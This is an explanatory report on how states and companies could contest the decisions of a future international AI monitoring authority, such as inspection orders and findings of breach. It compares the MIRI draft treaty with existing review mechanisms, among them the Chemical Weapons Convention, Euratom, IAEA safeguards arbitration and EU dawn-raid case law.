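# Independent complaint and review mechanisms for decisions of international organizations, and their use against an AI monitoring authority

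## What an AI monitoring authority would decide, and why ordinary courts could not review it

International organizations are bodies that states create by treaty to do work that no state can do well alone. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and the World Bank lends money for dams and roads. Many of their decisions bind states, and some seriously harm companies or private people, who may lose a contract, a home or the use of a bank account. Those affected can seldom challenge a decision in an ordinary court, because most countries shield international organizations from lawsuits. Since the 1920s, states have created a scattered set of substitutes, including treaty clauses that send disputes to judges or arbitrators, tribunals for the organizations' own staff, and panels that hear complaints from villagers who lose land to a project.

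Anyone who disagreed with an international AI monitoring authority would face the same difficulty. Some governments and researchers want a body that would track AI chips (the specialized processors used to train and run AI systems), inspect the sites that house them and rule on breaches of an AI treaty. No such authority exists yet, and most proposals for its powers lack detail.

### The calls of 2026

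Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that states should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves most detailed duties for later. He added that AI may need an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which manages global telecommunications networks (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). In the same week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, supporting binding international government oversight of the most advanced AI models.

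Two months later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework could start modestly, with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). On 24 November he described the UN's two existing AI bodies to the Security Council (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence, but neither role involves sending out inspectors.

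Academic lawyers have gone a little further. Jianyun Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) builds on a Chinese initiative of July 2025 and argues for founding a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization by treaty to harmonize safety standards and monitor compliance. Huang lists dispute resolution among the advantages of this design but does not work out a procedure. Seeing how someone might contest a ruling requires an actual text with articles, deadlines and voting rules.

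### A draft with enough detail to test

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards artificial superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty that would halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. Its fifteen articles appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters admit there that they are not well versed in international law, and both versions are meant as illustrations for real negotiators to rework.

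The MIRI draft is an extreme test case. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist, and Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that it is too late to call for a halt. A body that grew out of the UN talks would probably have narrower powers. The draft is still useful because it spells out the kinds of decision that any authority would have to make if it inspected sites and ruled on breaches.

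Two organs would make the authority's decisions. An executive council, a small group of member states that decides the main questions on behalf of all, would set policy and approve inspections. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would do the daily work under the council.

The most intrusive of the council's powers is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under Article X any party may request one, and the council may also propose one after the technical body has analysed incoming intelligence. An inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Once the council calls the inspection, the state where the site lies has 24 hours to grant access. During those hours officials of a party may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year on its territory, though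 the council could change that figure. An inspection order is a decision that obliges a state or a site operator to let inspectors in. States and operators need a quick way to object to such an order, because once an inspector has learned a trade secret, the disclosure cannot be undone.

A finding of breach, the council's formal ruling that a state has violated the agreement, is more serious because of the consequences Article XI attaches to it. The council could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Article XII lists cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware as such actions, and the parties would promise in advance not to treat a measured action of this kind as aggression. A state with credible evidence of its own could act before any finding, and the council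 would review the action afterwards. Article II also puts the accused at a disadvantage, because whoever develops AI beyond the limits without authorization "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence.

Under Article VIII, a Research Controls division inside the technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited, which they must stop. Restricted research includes better training methods for general-purpose AI and the design of more efficient AI chips. Every government would have to enforce the classification with penalties severe enough to deter violations. An official's judgement about where a category ends could therefore force a laboratory to abandon a line of research.

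Article III would also give the Director-General emergency powers. Where delay "poses a security risk", he or she could immediately change the limits on training, the size at which a chip cluster must be housed in a declared facility, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If it makes a company's ongoing training run illegal, 30 days may be long enough to ruin the project.

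Companies would deal with the authority mostly through routine decisions that attract less attention. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic steps in the computation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from physically present inspectors representing the United States and China, and either side may refuse or demand modifications. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities or withhold approval for moving chips between sites. If it could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

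### How a complaint would run under Article XI

Article XI of the MIRI draft is its dispute clause, which sets out how the parties settle disagreements and who decides them. A state with a concern notifies the state it complains about and informs the Director-General and the council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state may ask the council to help adjudicate and may request a challenge inspection. The council shares the relevant information it has. It may also have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The council then rules. Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling and provides no appeal to a court, an arbitrator or any other independent body.

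The omission looks deliberate, or at least the drafters worked from a fuller model. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commentary on Article XI mentions that the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which they borrowed, also lets states take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their own text does not.

The procedure is fast because Scher and colleagues hope that states will wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. This is a serious argument against adding an ordinary appeal. A government that believes its rival is weeks away from superintelligence will not wait through two years of written pleadings, and may resort to sabotage or bombing instead. An independent panel could still avoid this delay by working to a deadline of days, or by examining a ruling after it had taken effect.

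Only parties, which are states, can start the Article XI procedure, so a cloud company whose chips the authority had ordered switched off would have to persuade its government to take up the case. Researchers and organizations may ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change a category, and the division is supposed to respond. But the division is also the office that set the category, and the draft sets no time limit for its answer and does not require it to give reasons for a refusal. Whistleblowers could report violations to the technical body in confidence, and states would have to protect them from retaliation, but they could not complain to anyone about the authority itself.

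Even for states, the clause works badly when the complaint is against the authority. Any party may raise concerns about how the agreement is carried out, which seems broad enough to include a mistaken inspection order, but the steps that follow assume that a second state will acknowledge the concern and clarify. A government that thought the technical body had wrongly shut down a data centre could turn only to the council, which supervises the technical body and may have approved the shutdown. The deadlines for handling a concern are also too long for disputes over inspections. Inspectors must get in within 24 hours of the council's call, so they could be inside the building before the 36 hours allowed just to acknowledge the concern had run out.

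### A council of fifteen or a council of two

With no outside reviewer, a state's real protection is its vote in the council, and the two versions of the draft differ on this. The earlier version proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a broad membership structure. The MIRI version of November 2025 proposes a coalition around two powers.

| | Earlier version, on the book's website | MIRI version, November 2025 |
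|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the council, no veto | Consensus of the council |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority vote if consensus fails | Council approval, with a veto for each member |
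| Slow decisions on training runs | Silence for 30 days counts as approval; the agency may extend the period, and parties may appeal "excessive delays" to the Director-General or the council | No right to appeal delays; inspectors for both powers must approve in writing |
| Assembly of all parties | Meets yearly, one vote each, considers compliance matters | None, apart from a review conference every three years |
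| Changing the treaty | Any party may propose an amendment; all must accept it | The council decides by consensus; other parties may only make recommendations |

Under the earlier version, eight votes out of fifteen could send inspectors into the United States or China as easily as into Brazil. Under the later one, the council acts by consensus and China has a seat, so if the United States suspected an undeclared chip cluster in China and requested a challenge inspection, China could block it. The United States could block an inspection on its own soil in the same way. If both powers suspected a site in Brazil and agreed to an inspection, Brazil would have 24 hours. The council may invite Brazil to join its deliberations, but Brazil has no vote.

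Brazil does keep a say over which inspectors are sent, since Article X requires both the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the team. The technical body is to maintain lists of approved inspectors, presumably so that a state cannot stall by rejecting one name after another. The draft does not specify what happens if a state approves nobody.

The veto covers more than inspections. All "proactive" council decisions need consensus, and a finding of breach is on any natural reading a proactive decision. The draft does not require a council member to recuse itself when it is the accused, so each of the two powers could block a finding against itself. The same applies to the review of Protective Actions. If American forces destroyed a data centre in a third country, the council could declare the strike disproportionate only with American consent.

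Scher and colleagues acknowledge this inequality. They consider American and Chinese participation necessary for any workable agreement, and they want few states to control the text so that it can be changed quickly. If the council deadlocked, both powers would still have information, because each would run its own verification effort and the technical body would share everything it received with both. Between these two, intelligence and deterrence would serve many of the functions that a court serves elsewhere. The lack of an appeal matters much more for everyone else. A third state could not amend the treaty to add one. It could leave, but only on twelve months' notice and after surrendering or disabling its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it would still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

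The earlier version spreads the risk more evenly, and its assembly lets small states speak. But a majority of fifteen governments is still a political body judging its own decisions. A state that lost the vote for diplomatic reasons could not get a ruling on whether its legal argument was correct.

### Why not simply sue?

An aggrieved company that sued where it does business would face the obstacle of immunity, which protects an international organization from suit and enforcement in national courts. Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the UN the immunities it needs for its purposes, and a 1946 convention makes it immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives the protection. These rules have served as a model, and states have granted similar protection to other organizations by separate treaties or in national legislation.

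Immunity from national courts is meant to keep an international organization independent. The organization has no territory of its own, so it rents offices in one country's capital and sends its staff into other countries. If local judges could give it orders, every member state would regain through its courts the control it gave up in the treaty. The operator of a suspected data centre, for example, could obtain an injunction an hour before a monitoring authority's inspectors arrived. The 24 hours could then pass while lawyers argued about jurisdiction and lorries took the chips away overnight. Courts in four countries could also reach four different results on the same finding of breach.

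Immunity prevents courts from ruling on whether an act was unlawful, but it does not make the act lawful. The states that wrote the 1946 convention knew this, and they required the UN to offer other ways to settle private-law disputes, such as a supplier's claim over an unpaid bill. That duty does not cover an inspection order or a finding of breach, because these are exercises of public power. Courts in some countries have narrowed immunity, but claimants should still expect it to apply.

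The MIRI draft contains no immunity clause. A finished treaty would almost certainly have one, since few people would agree to serve as inspectors if any country they visited could take them to court. Many inspectors would also represent the United States or China directly, and foreign states have their own immunity for official acts.

National courts would still have some role, because the authority would depend on governments to carry out its decisions, and people can often sue their own government. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might centralize chips by using its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to pay compensation. An owner could sue over the amount. A researcher fined for prohibited work could contest the fine. But the court would rule only on the national measure, and the authority's classification or finding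 behind it would stand. A government that lost the case would have to choose between disobeying its own court and breaching the treaty.

### What the International Court of Justice can do

The remaining court is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the principal court of the United Nations. It decides cases between states and gives advisory opinions, which are answers to legal questions asked by authorized UN organs and agencies.

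In a case before the court, both sides must be states and both must have consented to its jurisdiction, often through a dispute clause in a treaty they have joined. The judgment binds them. So nobody could bring a case there against the monitoring authority, and a company could not bring one against anybody. A state could sue another state, for instance for knowingly supplying false information to trigger an inspection, but only if both had consented, and the MIRI draft does not provide for that consent. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's jurisdiction in general.

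An advisory opinion needs no defendant, so it is useful when the dispute is really with an organization. The General Assembly and the Security Council may request one, as may other UN organs and agencies that the Assembly has authorized. A state that wants an opinion has to win a vote in one of these bodies, because it cannot request one on its own. The opinion is not binding in itself, although governments and organizations find it awkward to ignore.

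### Five questions for any review mechanism

The substitutes for ordinary courts differ widely, so this report compares them on five questions that matter for an AI monitoring authority. For example, a tribunal with excellent judges is of no use to a company that may not appear before it, and an office that accepts complaints from anyone is of little help if it can only write a report.

1. *Who may complain?* Lawyers call the right to bring a complaint before a given body standing. It may belong to states only, or extend to companies, to employees, or to people who live near a site.

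2. *About which decisions?* A body that hears employment grievances cannot touch an inspection order. Some mechanisms cover only the organization's failure to follow its own policies, so that a harmful decision which respected every policy falls outside them.

3. *To whom?* The reviewer may be a court, a panel of outside experts, or the organ that took the decision in the first place. What counts is who appoints the reviewers, who can dismiss them, and whether they can bind the organization or merely advise it.

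4. *Under what standard of review?* The phrase refers to how closely a reviewing body examines a decision. Take a state that objects to an inspection. A reviewer confined to procedure would check that the council had voted properly and that this was not the twenty-first inspection of the year. A more searching one would ask whether the council had credible information at all. At the far end the reviewer decides the matter afresh and forms its own view of the site. The further it goes, the more evidence it must see, and much of the evidence would come from national intelligence services, which commonly share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on.

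5. *With what effect, and how fast?* A successful complaint may cancel a decision, bring compensation, or produce nothing but a recommendation. Much depends on what happens in the meantime. Suspensive effect is the rule that an organization may not carry out a decision while a challenge to it is pending. If every complaint had this effect, a guilty operator would complain at once and use the time to move the chips. If none had it, an innocent operator would win its case months after the inspectors had seen everything.

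## Contesting an inspection order before inspectors enter

Most inspections end before a court could hold a hearing. Inspectors who suspect a site of making chemical weapons may stay for at most 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more. The tyre maker Michelin waited about a year and a half for judges to rule on a search of its premises. Anyone who objects to an inspection can do so before the order goes out, when the inspectors arrive, or after they have left.

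### Before the order goes out

The best-known early check is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article IX (*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives each member the right to request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The requesting state writes to the OPCW's executive council and Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request names the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion, then starts assembling a team.

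The council has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Stopping it requires a vote of three quarters of all the council's members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The council can keep discussing the case after that, but this may not delay the inspectors.

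To stop an inspection, 31 of the council's 41 members would have to agree within half a day. A delegate who abstains, or who cannot reach a minister in time, in effect helps the inspection go ahead. Diplomats call this a red-light procedure because the inspection proceeds unless the council stops it. The request also has to meet only a very low standard. A state that sincerely suspects the wrong factory has not made a frivolous or abusive request, so its request should pass.

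Under both versions of the MIRI draft treaty, by contrast, a challenge inspection cannot start until the council votes for it. If the earlier version's fifteen-member council adopted the chemical weapons rule, an inspection would no longer need eight votes to start and would go ahead unless twelve members voted to stop it. The change would matter even more on a council made up only of the United States and China. If one requested an inspection of the other, neither could vote, so they would lose the power to block each other's inspections. That may be a good reason to adopt the rule, but it is also a reason to expect both countries to resist it.

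No one knows how the 12-hour filter would work in practice. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments have preferred missions designed for each case, for example in Syria, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. The organization still trains for challenge inspections, though 51 member states had not yet told it where an inspection team should enter their country.

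Governments' reluctance to request challenge inspections is more likely due to the political repercussions of making a formal accusation than to the filter, which can hardly explain it. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites after a suspected chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Syria's supporters would have had little hope of finding the 31 votes needed to block one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) conclude in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not use the procedure when a great power backs the suspected violator.

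For an AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an unexplained anomaly in a site's computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, without an accuser. An operator could then no longer object that the request was "frivolous" or "abusive", because those words describe an accuser's conduct. It would instead need to show that the reading, from an electricity meter for example, was wrong or had an innocent cause, such as a test of the cooling system. A few engineers with access to the data might settle that within hours, whereas 41 governments arguing about another government's good faith could not be expected to decide so quickly.

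### At the gate

Once the inspectors arrive, the dispute is over what they may see rather than whether they may enter. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for chemical weapons. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands at the point of entry. It then has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site. If the two sides disagree about where that edge lies, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours. Access to the site must begin within 108 hours of the team's landing, so five days may pass between the notice and access.

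Under the convention's system for protecting secrets, called managed access, the state and the inspection team negotiate how much the inspectors see of each place. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They may ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of touring them all, or let only one inspector into an especially sensitive room. Laboratory tests can be limited to the presence or absence of banned chemicals, so that they do not reveal a company's recipe for a legal product.

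A state that uses these rights to hold something back must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withholds is unrelated to the suspected breach, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The state may take account of its constitution's rules on property and searches, but it may not use them to evade the convention. In the United States, for example, the law that implements the convention requires officials to get a search warrant if a site's owner refuses consent. The inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that are effective, and they may not keep irrelevant material. No national of the accusing or the accused state may be on the team, although the accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees.

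Much of this would suit a data centre, but the permission to log off computers would not, because the computers are what inspectors would come to examine, whereas at a chemical plant they are incidental. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspectors looking for sarin only have to establish whether it is present, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. To tell the two apart, inspectors might have to look at code, training data or the model itself, which are the operator's most valuable secrets.

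*Article X* of the earlier MIRI draft requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to pass on to the council only what is pertinent to the treaty. It lists no protective measures that an operator may insist on before inspectors enter. A workable list might let the operator hide customers' names, require inspectors to run an agreed program on the machines and see only its result, or confine the examination of model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make a model work) to a locked room on site. The operator would still have to offer some other proof wherever it refused access.

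#### When the operator refuses

Managed access assumes that inspectors are let in. The treaty that founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covers cases where they are refused. Under Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the European Commission's nuclear inspectors may enter places and see data at all times, as far as necessary to check that civilian nuclear material has not been diverted. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission must apply to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who has three days to decide whether to order a compulsory inspection. If the President issues the order, the national authorities must make sure that the inspectors get in.

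Where there is "danger in delay", the Commission may issue the order itself and then promptly submit it to the President for approval. The inspectors could finish before a judge has read the order, but the Commission would still have to defend its decision soon, to someone who does not work for it. In both procedures the authority must apply to the judge, so an operator who cannot reach a lawyer at night loses nothing by responding slowly.

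Article 81 does not specify what the President should examine, whether the operator has a right to be heard, or what happens to the inspectors' notes if the President later withholds approval. Past practice gives little guidance. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* (Kilb, 2015) summarizes the Commission's powers and its practice in infringement cases and sanctions, but mentions no court order under Article 81. Perhaps operators admit the inspectors because they know an order could follow within three days. They also have a strong reason to cooperate because they depend on nuclear fuel, which the Commission can take away as a sanction.

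#### When the state refuses

Euratom's judge can rely on national police to get inspectors into a private company's site. Outside Europe, the International Atomic Energy Agency faced a harder case in 1993, when a government itself refused to let inspectors in.

North Korea had told the agency that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in a small quantity, but samples from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon indicated that it had done so several times. On 9 February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones, of two places that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no nuclear purpose. The agency's Board of Governors, its executive council, looked at American satellite photographs and on 25 February declared access "essential and urgent". Under the agency's standard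 inspection agreement, a state must act without delay once the Board has made that declaration. Beginning a formal dispute does not suspend this duty.

North Korea did not comply. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that obliged it to accept inspections. The Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 1 April, and in May the Council called on it to honour its obligations. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, in return for talks with the United States. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

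North Korea complained that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country. An independent ruling on that point would have taken away one of its excuses, but it is hard to believe that North Korea would then have opened the waste sites. A judge's order works where police will enforce it, or where the loser has more to gain from staying in the system than from leaving. Most data centre operators are in that position, and so are most of the countries that host them, since they depend on others for chips. A government that has decided to build a forbidden system in secret is not, and a review procedure will not change its mind. But review can help other governments distinguish such a government from one with an honest objection.

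### After the inspectors leave

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council reviews the case after the inspection team has reported. It must consider whether the accused state broke the convention, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Both states may take part in this review, unlike in the 12-hour vote. If the council finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. This may slightly deter a malicious government, but it does not compensate the factory's owner, who has no role in the procedure.

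The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. Before the final report circulates, the state may mark confidential information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The organization's staff decide whether to accept the state's proposals, but they must consider them and adopt them wherever possible.

Companies in the European Union have a much stronger remedy, because they can go to court themselves. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, searches offices for signs of price-fixing in what lawyers call dawn raids. The Commission's inspection order must state the subject and purpose of the inspection. The company has to let the inspectors in, and the Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021) says that inspectors need not justify the order at the door. The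 company may then ask the EU's General Court to annul the order.

Suing does not automatically suspend an inspection. A company can ask the court for interim measures, even on an emergency basis, but the court may refuse. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission's Extensive "Dawn Raid" Powers* (2024) describes how Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, failed to obtain any. The court's order also confirmed that the Commission must be allowed access to a company's information on servers outside the EU. An AI monitoring authority would often need records held abroad too, because an operator can keep its machines in one country and its records in another.

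The best-documented case of courts annulling inspection orders after a raid concerns French supermarkets. In February 2017 the Commission searched the premises of Casino and Intermarché and copied the contents of computers. It suspected them of exchanging information about the discounts they obtained from suppliers and about their future commercial plans. The companies sued, and the General Court asked the Commission for the evidence it had held when it ordered the raids, according to White & Case's *The EU Court of Justice annuls the inspection decisions* (the firm represented the two chains' joint purchasing company). In October 2020 the court found too little evidence to support the suspicion about commercial plans and annulled that part of the orders.

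The companies appealed over the rest. Most of the remaining evidence came from interviews with suppliers, which the Commission had not properly recorded. *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) explains that this broke a legal duty, and that without the interviews the orders lacked "sufficiently serious indicia" of wrongdoing. In March 2023, six years after the raids, the court annulled the rest of the orders.

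The Commission dropped the whole investigation on 17 April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Casino, Intermarche Fend Off EU Antitrust Probe After Court Win* (2023) reported. In a statement that IEU Monitoring reproduced, the Commission stressed that this did not clear the companies. It did not say what it had done with the copied files, but it had lost the legal basis for using them in that case, whether or not it returned them.

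The Michelin judgment of July 2025 shows how a court can stop investigators from using some of the evidence they seized. The Commission had raided the company in early 2024 over suspected price coordination. The judges found that the Commission had lacked serious enough grounds for the period before 16 January 2019 and annulled the inspection order for that period only. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), they also found the Commission's reasoning unclear. The European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) reports that the Commission cannot use any seized evidence that relates to the earlier period.

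These courts apply a much stricter standard of review than the chemical weapons filter. They require the authority to produce the information it had on the day it signed the order. A court reviewing an AI monitoring authority would have to require the same of intelligence reports. A government that had supplied satellite pictures or intercepted messages might rather lose the case than show them.

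The EU remedy also depends on court review of the final decision, which the MIRI draft lacks. Barring the Commission from using a file is effective because judges can check whether its final decision rests on lawful evidence and overturn it if it does not. An executive council that decides on a finding of breach by political vote faces no such review. Its members would still know what an unlawful inspection had found, and they would not have to admit that it influenced their votes.

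### Twenty-four hours at a data centre

Suppose a future monitoring authority suspects a data centre in Brazil of training a model above the permitted size. It gives 24 hours' notice of an inspection, as in the MIRI draft. The operator insists that it uses its chips to forecast the weather and that the authority has misread its electricity use. The timetable below lists existing safeguards by when they could apply, counting from the moment the inspection order arrives. No treaty combines them in this way.

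| Hour | What happens | Possible safeguard | Where it exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | The council receives the request; the operator knows nothing | Three quarters of the council may stop the inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 0 | The order reaches Brazil and the operator; officials start watching the exits | The order must state its subject and purpose | EU competition law |
| 1 | The operator's lawyers object while the inspectors travel | A judge may suspend all or part of the order | EU competition law |
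| 24 | The inspectors reach the gate | The operator shields unrelated secrets and offers other proof | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 25 | If the operator refuses entry, the authority applies to a judge | A decision by hour 97, or urgent entry with approval afterwards | Euratom |
| 108 | The inspectors must leave, if they entered at hour 24 | An 84-hour limit on the visit | Chemical Weapons Convention |
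| About day 25 | Brazil receives the draft report | It may mark unrelated confidential data | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Months or years later | The dispute reaches a council or a court | Costs for an abusive request; annulment of an unlawful order | Chemical Weapons Convention; EU competition law |

If inspectors are due at hour 24, a Euratom-style judge with three days to decide would rule on an objection filed at hour 1 at hour 73, two days after they were due. A judge who had to decide by hour 20 could check the address, the number of inspections Brazil had already received that year and the electricity figures, but she could hardly form her own view of what the chips were doing. The review before entry would therefore have to be narrow, with a fuller one later.

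Supporters of surprise inspections will say that even this is too much, because every check before entry gives a guilty operator time to hide evidence. They are plainly right about some evidence. Someone can delete a model's weights and training records in minutes, or carry a copy out in a coat pocket. The chemical weapons rules would not stop someone from carrying out a copy, since Part X exempts people and private cars leaving the site from inspection. The rules also allow days of delay, which is easier to accept for chemicals that leave traces in soil and on walls than for deleted software, which may leave no comparable traces. The MIRI draft is better suited to the problem because it gives only one day of notice and provides for searches of people at the exits.

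But the warning comes from the inspection notice, and a review need not make that warning longer. The operator in Brazil could start deleting data at hour 0 whether or not a judge was reviewing the evidence. If a judge reviews it before hour 0, the operator gets no warning during the review, and the authority loses only the hours the judge needs. The main risk at that stage is a leak. A council of 41 governments, or even 15, is likely to include one friendly to the accused, so a single judge on call would be safer than a council vote. After hour 0, a review can take place while the inspectors travel, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires of its council.

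The harm a delay does also depends on what the authority knows before it sends inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want the authority to rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, with site visits as a backup. An operator cannot delete the grid company's records. The authority could safely wait for a judge if it already held such records, but not if it depended entirely on what it found inside the building.

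Inspectors can also preserve evidence without reading it. When a company under a dawn raid claims that a document is confidential advice from its lawyers, the Commission's inspectors can put an unread copy in a sealed envelope until the company has had a chance to go to court. Inspectors in Brazil could similarly enter at hour 24 and seal the disputed machines in place until a judge ruled. For those three days, they would see neither the operator's secrets nor any evidence against it. Sealing the machines would not recover anything the operator had deleted before the inspectors arrived. It would also take the machines out of service, and if they really were forecasting the weather, somebody would have to pay for the forecasts Brazil lost.

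## How a state disputes a ruling under a treaty's dispute clause

The ruling that follows a few days of inspection can bind a country for years. Suppose the executive council of a future monitoring authority decides that the data centre in Brazil did train a forbidden model and tells Brazil to give up the chips, but Brazil's engineers still insist that the inspectors misread the logs. The treaty's dispute clause determines where Brazil can take that argument.

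Most clauses begin with consultation between the government and whoever it disagrees with. If talks fail, the government may bring the question to the organization's council, where other governments sit. Some treaties then allow the dispute to go outside the organization, either to arbitrators whom the two sides choose for that case or to the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

A state's options depend on whether its dispute is with another state or with the authority. If Brazil's dispute is with the United States, which accused it, a treaty can send both states to the International Court of Justice. If the dispute is with the authority, which is not a state, the court can give at most an advisory opinion. Unless the treaty provides for arbitration, the authority then makes the final judgment on its own decision.

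### Nuclear safeguards: arbitration for everything except the main finding

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons each sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which lawyers usually cite as INFCIRC/153. The agency is a party to each agreement, so a dispute about one is between a state and an organization.

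Paragraph 20 of the model requires the state and the agency to consult, if either asks, about any question of what the agreement means or how it applies. Under paragraph 21, the state may put such a question to the agency's Board of Governors, and the Board must invite the state to join the discussion. This matters because most countries have no seat on the Board.

Paragraph 22 lets either side demand arbitration if talks fail. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chairman. If a side has not appointed its arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators have not elected a chairman within a further 30, either side may ask the President of the ICJ to make the appointment. A reluctant side can delay the tribunal by about two months but cannot prevent it from forming. A decision requires two of the three arbitrators' votes and binds both the state and the agency.

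Few organizations offer a state this much, but paragraph 22 excludes disputes about a finding under paragraph 19 or about anything the Board does as a result. Paragraph 19 lets the Board find that the agency "is not able to verify" that a state has kept its nuclear material away from weapons. The Board can then report the state to the UN Security Council, cut off the agency's assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. The Board can make this finding without proof that any material is missing, as long as inspectors cannot rule it out, so in practice the state has to dispel the doubt. The Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to do so, but no outsider checks whether the Board has given it that opportunity.

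A state cannot use arbitration to gain time, because paragraph 18 lets the Board call for "essential and urgent" action without waiting for the arbitration to end. The Board used this power against North Korea in 1993.

Governments knowingly kept arbitrators from hearing disputes about possible diversion, the movement of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. According to *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023), negotiators debated the question and the agency's secretariat proposed the exclusion. Member states agreed because they did not want to weaken the agency's own power to judge non-compliance. Their concern was reasonable, since three arbitrators who first meet two months after the event are poorly placed to decide whether a country is hiding a bomb. But the exclusion means that a state can take its smaller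 disputes to a tribunal, but not the one that may bring sanctions.

An older type of agreement covers only particular material or facilities, often because the country that supplied them insisted on it. The supplier, the recipient and the agency are all parties, and a tribunal can have up to five members. An AI treaty might need something similar, since one country often exports the chips that another houses.

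Fisher and Mayhew report that, as of 2022, neither the agency nor any state had invoked arbitration under either kind of clause, although 185 states had safeguards in force by the end of 2021. The agency had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. In Fisher and Mayhew's view, all six cases fell within the exception. Romania's case involved little dispute, because its new government invited the inspectors in 1992 to look into plutonium work that the Ceaușescu regime had failed to declare.

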